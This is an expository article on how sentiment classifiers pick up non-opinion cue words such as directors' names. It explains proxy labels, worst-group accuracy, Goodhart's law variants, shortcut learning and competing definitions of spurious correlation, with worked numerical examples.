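# Cue words in sentiment classifiers: how a proxy for sentiment replaces the sentiment itself

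## How a sentiment classifier is trained and scored

A sentiment classifier is a program that predicts whether a text expresses a favourable or an unfavourable opinion. Review sites, market researchers and recommender systems use classifiers on more text than anyone has time to read. Developers usually train a classifier on texts already labelled positive or negative. A program adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its predictions match the labels as closely as possible. The predictions can match the labels closely without being based on the opinion in the text.

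In *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, Wang and Culotta (2020) fitted one of the simplest classifiers of this kind to 10,662 sentences from film reviews and examined the weight it gave to each word. The words with large positive weights included "enjoyable" and "masterpiece", but also "animated" and "spielberg". Those with large negative weights included "boring" and "failure", but also "heavy" and "seagal" (from Steven Seagal, an actor known mostly for martial-arts films). "Seagal" had a larger negative weight than "failure", a word that usually expresses a judgement, even though a critic who mentions Seagal may only be naming the cast.

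A cue word is any word whose presence shifts a classifier's prediction. Cue words that express an opinion themselves, such as "boring", are sentiment words. "Spielberg" is a cue word but not a sentiment word. Researchers commonly call such cues spurious, though they define the term differently. Wang and Culotta chose their eight words as illustrations, but they also report that annotators sorted 264 heavily weighted words from the same reviews by hand and put 90 in the same category as "Spielberg".

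### From labelled texts to weights

The classifier in that experiment was a logistic regression on word counts. Each training text comes with a label y, which is +1 for positive and −1 for negative. The program turns the text into a list of counts, one for every word in the vocabulary, and ignores the order of the words, which is why the method has the name "bag of words". Every word has a weight. The program multiplies each count x by the weight θ of its word and adds up the results to get a score:

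s = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θᵥxᵥ

where v is the size of the vocabulary. The logistic function then converts the score into a probability that the text is positive:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A score of zero gives a 50% probability that the review is positive. Large positive scores bring the probability close to 100%, and large negative scores bring it close to 0%. Suppose that "slow" has a weight of −0.5, "spielberg" has a weight of +1, and every other word in a short complaint about a slow film has a weight of zero. Without the director's name, the score is −0.5 and the probability is 38%, so the classifier correctly answers "negative". Adding the name raises the score to +0.5 and the probability to 62%, so the classifier wrongly answers "positive", although the complaint is the same.

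Training needs a measure of how bad a prediction is. Logistic regression uses the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−ys)). This loss is close to zero when the score is far from zero and has the same sign as the label, and it grows steadily as the score moves in the wrong direction. For the negative review in the example, the loss is 0.47 without the name and 0.97 with it. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation, means choosing the weights that minimise the average loss over the training texts.

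A program finds those weights by making many small corrections. For each text, it adjusts the weight of every word in it towards the text's label, and the adjustment is larger when the current prediction is worse. A favourable review that contains "masterpiece" once and "Spielberg" once therefore raises both weights by the same amount. Any difference between the two weights must come from the other reviews in which the words occur, because the loss depends only on word counts and labels, not on what the words mean.

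Many developers now start from a pretrained model instead. BERT, which Google researchers released in 2018, is a neural network first trained to fill in missing words in a large body of unlabelled text. To fine-tune such a model for sentiment, a developer adds a small output layer and continues training on the labelled reviews. The network computes its own features from the whole sentence, so "good" can contribute differently in "good" and in "not good", which is an improvement over counting words. But training still usually minimizes the average loss on labelled texts, so the model can learn to rely on a director's name if that lowers the loss. Fine-tuning is also short. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues note in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) that developers usually stop after a small fixed number of passes through the data because average accuracy on new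 texts levels off quickly.

### What the labels record

The target, meaning what the designer wants the classifier to detect, is the opinion a text expresses. Dataset builders can't feed that opinion directly into a training program, so they use a proxy, a measurable stand-in. Two of the most widely used sentiment datasets use different proxies.

The labels in the IMDb dataset come from the reviewers' own star ratings. For *Learning Word Vectors for Sentiment Analysis* (2011), Maas, Daly and colleagues collected 50,000 reviews from the Internet Movie Database, half for training and half for testing. They labelled reviews with four stars or fewer out of ten as negative and those with seven or more as positive, and left out the rest. The training data therefore contains no lukewarm reviews, and each review has only one label, even if it praises the acting and deplores the script.

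A rating can also differ from what the review conveys. *Seeing stars* (Pang and Lee, 2005) cites a film critic who warned readers that a review might not convey his overall impression of the film, which he hoped to capture in the grade. Pang and Lee also point out that critics use the scale differently, so two and a half stars out of four is a bad mark from one critic but can be a good one from another. IMDb's fixed cut-offs treat all reviewers alike, although dropping the middle of the scale presumably removes many doubtful cases.

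Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used an algorithm to flag 1,310 of the 25,000 IMDb test reviews as possibly mislabelled, and showed each one to five paid workers. For 725 reviews, or 2.9% of the test set, fewer than three of the five workers agreed with the label. A majority preferred the opposite label for 173 of these. The workers reached no majority on the other 552, so those labels are not clearly wrong, but readers disagreed about the text even though the star rating gave a definite label. The workers saw only the flagged reviews, so the full number of doubtful labels could be higher.

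SST-2, the two-class version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, takes its sentiment labels from readers instead of the reviews' writers. Socher, Perelygin and colleagues introduced the treebank in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank* (2013). They divided sentences from Rotten Tomatoes reviews by grammatical structure into 215,154 phrases, from single words to full sentences. Three annotators rated each phrase on a slider from "very negative" to "very positive". They saw the phrases in random order, so that the surrounding text could not influence their ratings. For the two-class task, the researchers dropped the neutral sentences, about a fifth of the total, which left 6,920 sentences for training, 872 for development and 1,821 for testing.

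These labels record how a sentence strikes a reader who has seen nothing else of the review, so they leave out what the writer meant by it in context, including any irony that depends on an earlier paragraph. Pang and Lee had already published the same sentences with a different kind of label, where each sentence inherited the verdict of the review it came from. When Socher and colleagues asked readers about the sentences one at a time, many turned out to be arguably neutral. Wang and Culotta trained on the version with inherited labels, which they call "IMDB", though it is separate from the dataset of 50,000 reviews. A sentence that only names the director could therefore enter their training data as a positive example.

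How often a sentence inherits the wrong label depends on which sentences are chosen. Wang and Culotta hand-checked 500 sentences from a second dataset, of Kindle book reviews, and found the inherited label correct for 484. They had chosen sentences containing words associated with sentiment, so this result is weak evidence of how accurate inherited labels are for sentences without such words.

### Word lists chosen by people and by counting

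In *Thumbs up?* (2002), an early application of machine learning to whole reviews, Pang, Lee and Vaithyanathan tested how well a classifier works when people choose its cue words. They asked two graduate students in computer science to list words that would indicate a positive or negative film review. The first student's list included "dazzling" and "brilliant" as positive words and "terrible" and "unwatchable" as negative ones. A program then counted the positive and negative words in each of 700 positive and 700 negative reviews, and labelled each review by the larger count.

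The two lists reached 58% and 64% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Their main weakness was that many reviews ended in a tie. This happened to 75% of reviews with the first list, mostly because they contained none of its ten words, and to 39% with the second. Pang and colleagues then compiled a third list of fourteen items, this time after checking how often words occurred in the reviews. It reached 69%, with ties in 16% of cases. Besides "superb" and "worst", it had "still" on the positive side and the question mark and exclamation mark on the negative side. Few people would have thought of "still" or the punctuation marks without seeing the counts, but they make sense, since critics concede that a film was still worth seeing or ask what the director was thinking. The 69% is somewhat inflated because the counts included the reviews used for testing.

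Learning weights for the whole vocabulary did better still. With 16,165 words and punctuation marks as features, three standard learning methods scored between 72.8% and 82.9%. The best result came from recording whether each word appeared and ignoring how often. Pang and colleagues also tried adjectives alone, since the students had proposed little else. Classifiers using the 2,633 adjectives in the vocabulary scored between 75.1% and 77.7%, while those using the 2,633 most frequent words of any kind scored between 80.3% and 81.4%. Some of that advantage must come from nouns and verbs that express opinions, such as "waste" or "love". But a method that searches the whole vocabulary for useful words will also find names. When Pang and Lee later looked for words typical of one rating band in a single critic's reviews, the words they found included "jennifer", which referred to many different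 people named Jennifer.

Pang and colleagues also read through the reviews to see why the task was harder than sorting texts by topic. They found many reviews that build up expectations and then reverse them. One critic writes that a film "should be brilliant", commends the plot, the actors and the supporting cast, and then concludes that it "can't hold up". Another spends most of a review on how awful a film is before admitting to having loved it. A person can easily understand both reviews, but a classifier that adds up word weights probably has trouble with them, because most of the words suggest the wrong sentiment and the sentence that gives the verdict is short. Pang and colleagues did not count how many errors came from such reviews, so this is only a plausible explanation of the remaining errors.

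### Accuracy and worst-group accuracy

Developers score a classifier by the percentage of its predictions that match the labels on texts held out from training. Testing on held-out texts exposes a model that has memorised its training texts, but the two sets normally come from the same source and share the same patterns of wording. If Spielberg's films mostly received good reviews in the training half, they mostly did in the test half too. Accuracy against the labels is thus a second proxy on top of the first, and using it to select models raises the problem known as Goodhart's law.

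Maas and colleagues found a severe case of this overlap in an older benchmark of 2,000 film reviews. For roughly half of the reviews in each test portion, the training portion contained a review of the same film with the same label, so a model could do well by memorizing character names. For IMDb, they put different films in the training and test sets. A bag-of-words classifier still reached about 88% on that harder split. Separating the films works against words specific to one film, but is less effective against directors, actors and genres, which recur across films.

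An imaginary corpus of 10,000 reviews, half of them positive, shows how little such a cue can lower a classifier's accuracy. "Spielberg" occurs in 400 of the reviews, and 320 of those are positive. "Masterpiece" occurs in 60, and 57 of those are positive. A cue's frequency is the share of texts that contain it, here 4% for "spielberg" and 0.6% for "masterpiece". Its purity is the share of those texts that carry the label the cue predicts, here 80% for "spielberg" and 95% for "masterpiece".

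A model that calls every review with the word "Spielberg" positive and classifies all the others correctly would be wrong only about the 80 negative Spielberg reviews.

| Group | Reviews | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Spielberg", positive | 320 | 320 | 100% |
| "Spielberg", negative | 80 | 0 | 0% |
| No "Spielberg", positive | 4,680 | 4,680 | 100% |
| No "Spielberg", negative | 4,920 | 4,920 | 100% |
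| All reviews | 10,000 | 9,920 | 99.2% |

The model cannot recognise a negative review of a Spielberg film, even though its accuracy of 99.2% would look excellent in a published comparison. A second model with 80 errors spread evenly across the corpus would have the same overall accuracy, but would classify about 99% of the negative Spielberg reviews correctly.

Worst-group accuracy distinguishes the two models. To compute it, the evaluator groups the texts by cue and label, as in the table, measures the accuracy within each group, and reports the lowest. The first model scores 0% and the second about 99%.

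Smaller gaps of this kind also occur in practice. Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the training data, words such as "never" and "nobody" were associated with contradiction. The model's average test accuracy was 82.5%, but its accuracy in the worst group was 65.7%. It had classified at least 99.9% of every group in the training data correctly, so the weakness showed only on new texts.

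Someone has to choose a cue before the measure can compare groups, so the effect of a cue that nobody suspects stays hidden in the average. The groups can also be very small. If the imaginary corpus is divided by "masterpiece" instead of "spielberg", only three negative reviews contain the word, so a single error lowers that group's accuracy by 33 percentage points.

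## Goodhart's law and what it says about a classifier

In the early 1970s, many central banks tried to control inflation by setting targets for the money supply. Of the several measures of the money supply, each bank tended to choose the one that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, often worst for the measure the bank had chosen. At a conference in Sydney that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account on a central-banking blog that appears to reproduce Goodhart's own encyclopedia entry, calls the remark a "humorous, throwaway line". It also says the regularity collapses because, when the authorities start to control people through a measure, those people have a reason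 to change their behaviour to meet the target.

The better-known wording came two decades later. Hoskin (1996), in *The 'awful idea of accountability'*, stated the law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". In *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an article about audits of British universities, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern restated it as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." One of her examples was the 2.1, the second-highest class of British degree. The more everyone expects students to get a 2.1, the less anyone can learn about a student from it.

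Goodhart described a relationship between two quantities, and Strathern a single measure that someone adopts as a goal. To apply either version to a sentiment classifier, we have to decide which of three candidate quantities is the measure.

### Three proxies in a chain

The label is a proxy for the opinion, a cue word such as "Spielberg" is a proxy for the label, and benchmark accuracy is a proxy for the classifier's ability to detect opinions. Labels and cue words are properties of texts, but accuracy is a property of classifiers, so pressure to raise accuracy changes which classifiers people keep without changing the texts.

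Errors accumulate from one proxy to the next. In the imaginary corpus of the previous section, 80% of the reviews that mention Spielberg have a positive label. Suppose that 97% of positive labels and 97% of negative labels match the reviewer's opinion. Then the share of Spielberg reviews that express a favourable opinion is 0.80 × 0.97 + 0.20 × 0.03, or about 78%. The loss is small, but the calculation assumes that label errors are unrelated to the name. If critics who admire Spielberg add half a star out of loyalty, his name will predict the rating better than it predicts the opinion in their reviews.

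El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, give a similar chain of proxies from academic life. Nobody can measure how good a scientist is, so institutions use the impact of the scientist's work instead, and then the number of citations. The paper describes ordinary training the same way. The goal is a low average loss on all the texts the classifier could be given, but nobody can compute that, so the program minimises the average loss on a sample. More data would bring the two losses closer together, but it would not bring the labels any closer to the opinions. As *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) points out, the learning objective is itself at best a proxy for the true one.

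### Four ways for a proxy to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimising a proxy can break its link with the target. The regressional variant requires only that the proxy contain random error. Suppose a film distributor wants the warmest reviews for a poster and picks the ones with the highest classifier scores. Some reviews score high because the critic loved the film, and others because they happen to mention popular names. The distributor therefore selects for popular names as well as warmth.

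The size of the effect is easy to calculate if opinions and scores follow a joint normal distribution. Let G be the strength of the favourable opinion in a review and M its score, both rescaled to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, and let ρ be the correlation between them. Then

G = ρM + √(1 − ρ²) · Z

where Z is noise with a mean of zero that does not depend on M. Averaging over all reviews with a score of m removes the noise:

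E[G | M = m] = ρm

If score and opinion have a correlation of 0.8, reviews that score three standard deviations above the mean are on average only 2.4 standard deviations above the mean in opinion. If the distributor keeps the top 10% of reviews, their average score is about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean and their average opinion 1.40. For the top 1%, the figures are 2.67 and 2.13. Reviews are still warmer under stricter selection, but the gap between score and opinion widens from 0.35 to 0.53. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable for any inexact measure.

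Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, derive a more general formula for a proxy of the form M = G + ξ, where ξ is the error and neither quantity has been rescaled. If a is the variance of the target, b the variance of the error and c the covariance of the two, the average target above a high threshold m is approximately

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c) · m

When the error is unrelated to the target, c is zero and the fraction is a / (a + b), which equals ρ², not ρ. The two formulas agree because M now varies more than G. If the correlation is 0.8 and the opinion has a standard deviation of one, a score three standard deviations above the mean is 3.75, and 0.64 × 3.75 is again 2.4.

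Extremal Goodhart occurs when the search for high scores leads to texts unlike those in which the relationship between score and sentiment was observed. In ordinary reviews, more words of praise usually mean a better opinion, but a text with forty superlatives is probably an advertisement or a joke. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two causes. The first is that a simple model may fit the ordinary range and fail outside it. A word-count score, for example, rises by the same amount with every "superb", although the fortieth adds almost no information about the writer's opinion. The second is that texts above some score may come from a different source, such as a marketing department, so that even a correct model of reviews no longer applies.

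A proxy can also fail because the person who relies on it intervenes. Critics tend to like a well-liked director's films and to name the director in their reviews, so the name and the praise have a common cause. If the operator of a review site notices the correlation and adds a line with the director's name to every review, the scores go up but nobody's opinion changes. Manheim and Garrabrant call this kind of failure causal Goodhart, and they call this form of it metric manipulation. It can happen even if the operator makes no statistical error.

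In adversarial Goodhart, someone with different aims makes the proxy fail. A publicist who knows that a site ranks films by classifier score can plant reviews full of cue words. The site may also create the incentive itself by paying for every review that scores as positive, and reviewers then learn to write "masterpiece" about films they disliked. Manheim and Garrabrant call this second case a cobra effect, after a story from colonial India in which people bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

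### When more pressure stops helping and when it does harm

In the normal case above, a higher score still means a better opinion on average, however strict the selection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang showed that this depends on how often the proxy makes very large errors. They also write the proxy as M = G + ξ, where G is the target and ξ is the error, keep only the candidates with the highest values of M, and work out what happens to G as the selection becomes stricter. Most of their results assume that the error is independent of the target. Majka and El-Mhamdi dropped that assumption.

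| Target | Error in the proxy | Average target as selection tightens | Result from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Keeps rising | El-Mhamdi and Hoang; Majka and El-Mhamdi |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Exponential | Rises, then levels off | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Power law | Rises, then falls back to its starting value | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |
| Exponential | Power law, with larger errors where the target is low | Falls to its minimum | Majka and El-Mhamdi |

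Huge errors are far more common under a power law than under a normal or exponential distribution. If a lukewarm review and an enthusiastic one both score above a high threshold, the lukewarm one needed a larger error to do so. With exponential errors, both exceed the threshold by the same margin on average, and they are equally likely to stay above it if it is raised. With power-law errors, the average margin grows with the size of the error needed, so the lukewarm review tends to exceed the threshold by more and is more likely to stay above a higher one.

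For errors with such heavy tails, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest, as a rough limit, keeping at least a share √(1/ρ² − 1) of the candidates, where ρ is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.99 the limit is 14%, and safely selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of about 0.99995. This rule is very cautious. In their calculations, when the target also followed a power law, the harm began only at much stricter selection. Heavier tails are not always worse, since in the dependent case that Majka and El-Mhamdi studied, the target fell faster when the error had a lighter tail.

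A word-count score shares at least one feature with the dangerous cases. A critic's approval presumably has an upper limit, but the score does not, since a text can repeat "masterpiece" a hundred times. The mathematics does not establish whether large errors are common enough in real reviews to make strict selection harmful, so that has to be tested empirically. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for studies of these distributions in real applications.

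*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reaches the related conclusion that a sufficiently capable agent maximising a proxy reward will cause a catastrophe unless its designer conveys an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. But if the agent's capabilities are limited enough, some proxy will improve on present performance, however little information the designer conveys. This theorem doesn't apply directly to a sentiment classifier, which does not act on the world, but the pattern is the same in that moderate optimisation of the proxy helps and strong optimisation does harm.

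### The argument, premise by premise

The case against trusting a classifier's accuracy rests on four premises:

1. The designer wants a classifier that detects the opinion in a text.
2. Training rewards agreement with the labels.
3. In the sample, some words that express no opinion predict the labels.
4. The training program adopts whichever predictors are cheapest to find.

The conclusion is that a classifier can have high accuracy and still fail wherever the cue and the opinion part.

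Some designers want to predict ratings rather than detect opinions. If a recommender system predicts how many stars a customer will give a film, its designer has good reason to let it use the director's name, because the rating is the target. The same classifier can work for this purpose but be unsuitable for a company that wants to know what its customers are complaining about.

Training rewards agreement with the labels, because the loss depends on nothing else about the target. In most reviews the label matches the opinion, so training usually rewards detecting the opinion too. But where they differ, a worse classifier can score higher. Imagine 10,000 reviews, 300 of which have a label that contradicts the text. A classifier that recognises every opinion correctly scores 97%. Suppose 70 of the reviews complain about a Spielberg film, and 50 of those are labelled positive because the critics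 were generous with their stars. A rival classifier gives the same answers as the first, except that it calls every review containing "Spielberg" positive. It gains 50 reviews and loses 20, so it scores 97.3%, and a developer who chooses by accuracy will choose it.

Annotators put about a third of the heavily weighted words in Wang and Culotta's list in the same category as "Spielberg". This supports the premise that words expressing no opinion can predict labels. But the premise concerns a particular sample, and a name that appears with praise in one decade's reviews may appear with complaints in the next.

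The claim that training adopts the predictors that are easiest to learn is the least certain of the four. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but when the researchers changed the positions, it did no better than guessing. It had learned where the shapes were rather than what they looked like. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the original pictures, because the moons were smaller, but the network did not learn that rule. A convolutional network, the kind common in image recognition, could not have used position in this way. Which predictor is easiest to learn therefore depends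 on the model's design as well as on the data.

For a bag-of-words classifier, a director's name is as easy to use as "masterpiece". A pretrained network can also use the way words combine, so it has more alternatives to the name. A cue's frequency also affects how quickly its weight grows. The premise is best understood as a tendency that varies from model to model.

The argument also depends on the test texts sharing the patterns of the training texts, an assumption missing from the list. Otherwise, a classifier that relied on names would lose accuracy and the developer would notice. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) makes the general point that a static benchmark is a fixed sample from a fixed distribution, so a high score on it cannot show that a model will do well once the distribution shifts.

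With that assumption added, it follows that a classifier can have high accuracy and still fail, but not that any given classifier does. The imaginary model in the previous section already shows that this is possible, with 99.2% accuracy overall and 0% on negative Spielberg reviews. To show that an actual classifier fails this way, we have to test it on texts where the cue suggests a different sentiment from the one the text expresses.

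### Whether the name fits

One objection is that none of this is Goodhart's law. When central banks set monetary targets, banks and borrowers changed their behaviour, and the old relationship between money and income collapsed. A training program uses a regularity in the reviews without changing it. In the imaginary corpus, 80% of the reviews that mention Spielberg are positive both before and after training.

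Goodhart's own work on machine learning supports the objection. In *Goodhart's law and machine learning*, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) model a statistician who fits a regression to clean data and people who then manipulate their own inputs, at some cost, to get a better prediction. They call the resulting error "Goodhart bias". The model would cover a reviewer who adds "Spielberg" to get a higher score, but not a critic who mentions him because he directed the film. *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, a forum post, likewise defines the problem as changing one variable and expecting another to follow.

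Other researchers use the term more broadly. Manheim and Garrabrant's regressional and extremal variants require only selection, without any intervention. El-Mhamdi and Hoang apply the law to a set of candidates, which may be the possible weights of a neural network, and count overfitting as an instance. Overfitting means matching the training data so closely that performance on new data suffers. They also simulated the choice of a recommendation algorithm. Their measure underestimated how strongly users get accustomed to what they see, yet it had a correlation of 0.8 with the goal across 100,000 randomly drawn candidates. Choosing the candidate with the best measure did not alter any of the candidates, but it led to one of the bad ones, which scored 986 on the goal while another reached 56,539.

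The objection is right about the cue word, because the correlation between "Spielberg" and the label is stable as long as nobody writes for the classifier. Calling its use an instance of Goodhart's law stretches the term. But the objection is wrong about accuracy, because developers act on that measure of their classifiers. Among a wide range of classifiers, the more accurate ones probably recognise opinions better. Among the few that remain after repeated selection for accuracy, the differences in accuracy may come from label errors and cue words instead, as with the 97.3% classifier above. *Why machines will still not rule the world* lists other ways developers can weaken the link between accuracy and recognising opinions, including training on public data that contains the test items and reporting results selectively.

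Researchers have not settled whether selection and intervention should both be called Goodhart's law. Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, in *On the strength of goodhart's law*, treat causality as a central question in formalising the law. The term is used broadly enough to be applied even to out-of-distribution tests, which use data deliberately unlike the training data. Researchers introduced these tests to catch weaknesses that ordinary benchmarks miss, yet *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) has the subtitle *An Example of Goodhart's Law*.

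### Shortcuts, underspecification and distribution shift

Researchers also describe the problem in three other ways, none of which requires a measure to become a target. Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. They distinguish these from overfitted rules, which work only on the training data. Shortcuts also work on new data from the same source, and the intended rule works on data from other sources too. This distinction explains better than Goodhart's law why a held-out test exposes a classifier that has memorised reviews but not one that relies on a director's name. The idea of a shortcut also applies to learners that are not optimised for a benchmark, such as the rats Geirhos and colleagues describe, which seemed to distinguish colours in a maze but were smelling the paint.

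D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) observe in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that models trained on the same data can have the same held-out accuracy and yet behave very differently on other data, even if they differ only in the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and the order of the examples. They call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many such models, because nothing in the procedure favours the one the designer would want. If one sentiment classifier ignores "Spielberg" and another, trained identically except for the seed, relies on the name, underspecification explains the difference, whereas if the cause were a general tendency to adopt easily learned predictors, we would expect the same fault in both.

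D'Amour and colleagues contrast this with structural failures, in which the unwanted feature improves accuracy. Their example is a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks may have reflected information that was not otherwise in the image, in which case the most accurate model had to use them. Spielberg's name likewise improves accuracy in the corpus with generous star ratings. Training the classifier several times helps to distinguish the two kinds of failure. If every copy makes the same mistakes on complaints about Spielberg films, the likely cause is the labels or the choice of reviews. If only some copies make them, the data allowed a better solution, but the training procedure did not reliably find it.

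Distribution shift means that the texts a classifier is used on differ from those it was trained on. This explains the timing of many failures, such as when a classifier works for years and then misjudges the reviews of a popular director's first flop. But some failures happen without any shift. The model misjudged the 80 negative Spielberg reviews in the imaginary corpus, which were there from the beginning. Distribution shift also doesn't explain why the texts changed. Sometimes the reason is chance or fashion, but where a score decides which reviews people see, Goodhart's original mechanism also applies, because writers have a reason to produce texts in which the cue doesn't match the opinion.

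## When a correlation between a word and a label counts as spurious

In the imaginary corpus, 80% of the reviews that mention Spielberg are positive, as are 95% of those that contain "masterpiece", so both words predict the label. Most people would want a classifier to use "masterpiece" and ignore "Spielberg", but the counts alone give no reason to treat the two words differently. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) point out in *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* that standard statistical learning has no concept of a spurious association, because training rewards the use of anything that carries information about the label.

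Researchers who call a correlation spurious are therefore making a judgement that the data does not contain, and their criteria differ. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, distinguish three usages. Some researchers, including Wang and Culotta, call a correlation spurious when there is no apparent reason for it, and others when it fails to hold in new contexts. The strictest usage covers every correlation between a single word and a label.

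Five cues show where the definitions differ. "Spielberg" and "horror" usually state facts about a film, "amazing" praises it, "not" reverses the meaning of other words, and "3 out of 10" gives the verdict as a number.

### Whether changing the word would change the label

Kaushik and colleagues take their definition from causal inference. Two things can be correlated because one affects the other or because something else affects both, which is called confounding. They call a cue spurious if its correlation with the label comes from confounding, so that changing the cue would not change the correct label. "Spielberg" is a clear example because the name and the praise have a common cause, and a complaint is still a complaint if another director's name replaces his.

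To find out which parts of a review bear on its sentiment, Kaushik and colleagues asked crowd workers to rewrite film reviews so that the opposite label would apply, without making unnecessary changes. "Horror" had a large negative weight in their word-count classifiers and "romantic" a large positive one, but they report that the workers never changed either word. This is plausible for genre words, though it can't be true of every word they list, since the list includes "even", which was also among the words that workers most often removed from negative reviews. "Amazing" was among the words that workers most often inserted to make a negative review positive. Under the causal definition, "horror" is therefore spurious but "amazing" isn't. The word "not" isn't spurious either, since deleting it from "the film is not good" reverses the opinion.

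It is harder to say whether "3 out of 10" is a spurious cue. One worker who changed "3 stars out of 10" to "8 stars out of 10" also changed "one of the worst ever scenes" to "one of the wildest ever scenes". If only the rating had changed, the review would have given eight stars while describing one of the worst scenes ever, and readers might have disagreed about the label. The effect of a cue depends on the rest of the text, even when the cue is a genre. "This horror film made nobody scream" is a complaint, but "this comedy made nobody scream" is not. Any general judgment about a word is therefore about the effect it usually has.

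The definition also depends on what the label records. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, notes that causation between text and label can run in either direction. SST-2 annotators read a sentence and then rated it, so the text caused the label. IMDb reviewers presumably had a verdict in mind that shaped both the text and the stars, and editing a published review doesn't change its stars. For IMDb, the causal definition therefore makes sense only if we ask which label a reader would give the edited text. By that standard, "Spielberg" remains spurious even if loyal critics give his films extra stars.

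### Treating every single-word correlation as spurious

*Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) argues that in tasks that require understanding language, every correlation between a single word and the label is spurious, because a competent reader does not judge a text by one word. "Amazing" can follow "not", or the writer can mean it sarcastically, so sentiment depends on how the words combine. The paper calls a task a competency problem if no single feature, such as the presence of a word, gives any information about the label. If positive and negative labels are equally common, half of the texts that contain any given word must then be positive.

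Under this definition, each of the words "Spielberg", "horror", "amazing" and "not" is spurious unless its purity is exactly 50%. The definition applies separately to "3" and "10" in "3 out of 10", unless phrases also count as features.

To explain how such correlations get into a dataset, Gardner and colleagues imagine a person who collects texts from a balanced source, in which half of the texts containing a given word are positive. Whenever the person draws a negative text that contains the word, they reject it with probability r and draw again. They keep all other texts. Let f be the share of texts in the source that contain the word, and let x = 1 for a text that contains it and y = 1 for a positive text.

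The person can end up with a positive text containing the word in two ways. Either the first draw is such a text, which has probability f/2, or the person rejects the first draw, which has probability fr/2, and gets such a text later. After a rejection the process starts again from the beginning, so the same unknown probability appears on both sides of the equation:

P(x = 1, y = 1) = f/2 + (fr/2) · P(x = 1, y = 1)

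Solving for it gives

P(x = 1, y = 1) = f / (2 − fr)

The probability of ending up with any text that contains the word, positive or negative, follows in the same way. The only addition is the chance f(1 − r)/2 that the first draw is a negative text with the word and the person keeps it:

P(x = 1) = f/2 + f(1 − r)/2 + (fr/2) · P(x = 1)

P(x = 1) = f(2 − r) / (2 − fr)

Dividing the first probability by the second gives the share of texts containing the word that are positive:

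P(y = 1 | x = 1) = 1 / (2 − r)

Among the remaining texts with the word, the positive share ranges from 50% if the person rejects nothing to 100% if they reject every negative one. A rejection probability of 0.75 gives 1/1.25, or 80%, which is the purity of "spielberg" in the imaginary corpus. Of 320 positive and 320 negative Spielberg reviews, the person rejects 240 negative ones, and 320 of the remaining 400 are positive.

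The result does not depend on f or the size of the dataset, so collecting more texts in the same way does not bring the share closer to 50%. In a sample of n texts that contain the word, the observed share varies around p = 1/(2 − r) with variance p(1 − p)/n. For "spielberg", the standard deviation is 2 percentage points with 400 reviews and 0.2 points with 40,000, so a larger sample only makes the estimate of the 80% more precise. Adding different contributors can help more than adding texts. Gardner and colleagues argue informally that unrelated biases cancel out when many people contribute to a dataset, but that shared biases remain, such as those from common habits of word use or from the instructions everyone received.

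Gardner and colleagues do not claim that people really discard texts from a balanced source, only that their model approximates the outcome of many biases. Eisenstein objects that they attribute single-word correlations too narrowly to the biases of the people who produce the data. The model can be misleading for film reviews. If most of Spielberg's films are good, 80% positive reviews may accurately describe what critics think of them, and there was never a balanced source from which someone rejected reviews.

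### A test for departures from 50%

The same model leads to a statistical test. If a word's true purity is 50%, the observed share p̂ in n texts has a standard deviation of about √(0.25/n), and the number of standard deviations between the observed share and 50% is

z = (p̂ − 0.5) / √(0.25/n)

The word "spielberg" has a share of 0.80 in 400 reviews, so z = 0.30/0.025 = 12. The word "masterpiece" has a share of 0.95 in 60 reviews, so z is about 7. The evidence of a correlation is stronger for "spielberg" despite its lower share because it occurs in more reviews.

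Someone who tests thousands of words will find some large deviations by chance. Gardner and colleagues allow for this with a Bonferroni correction, which divides the accepted risk of a false alarm by the number of words. With a risk of 1% and a vocabulary of 10,000 words, z must exceed about 4.75. A word that appears in 60 reviews then needs a purity of 81% to count as correlated with the label, a word in 400 reviews needs 62%, and a word in 5,000 reviews needs only 53%. In a large corpus, many common words will exceed a threshold this low.

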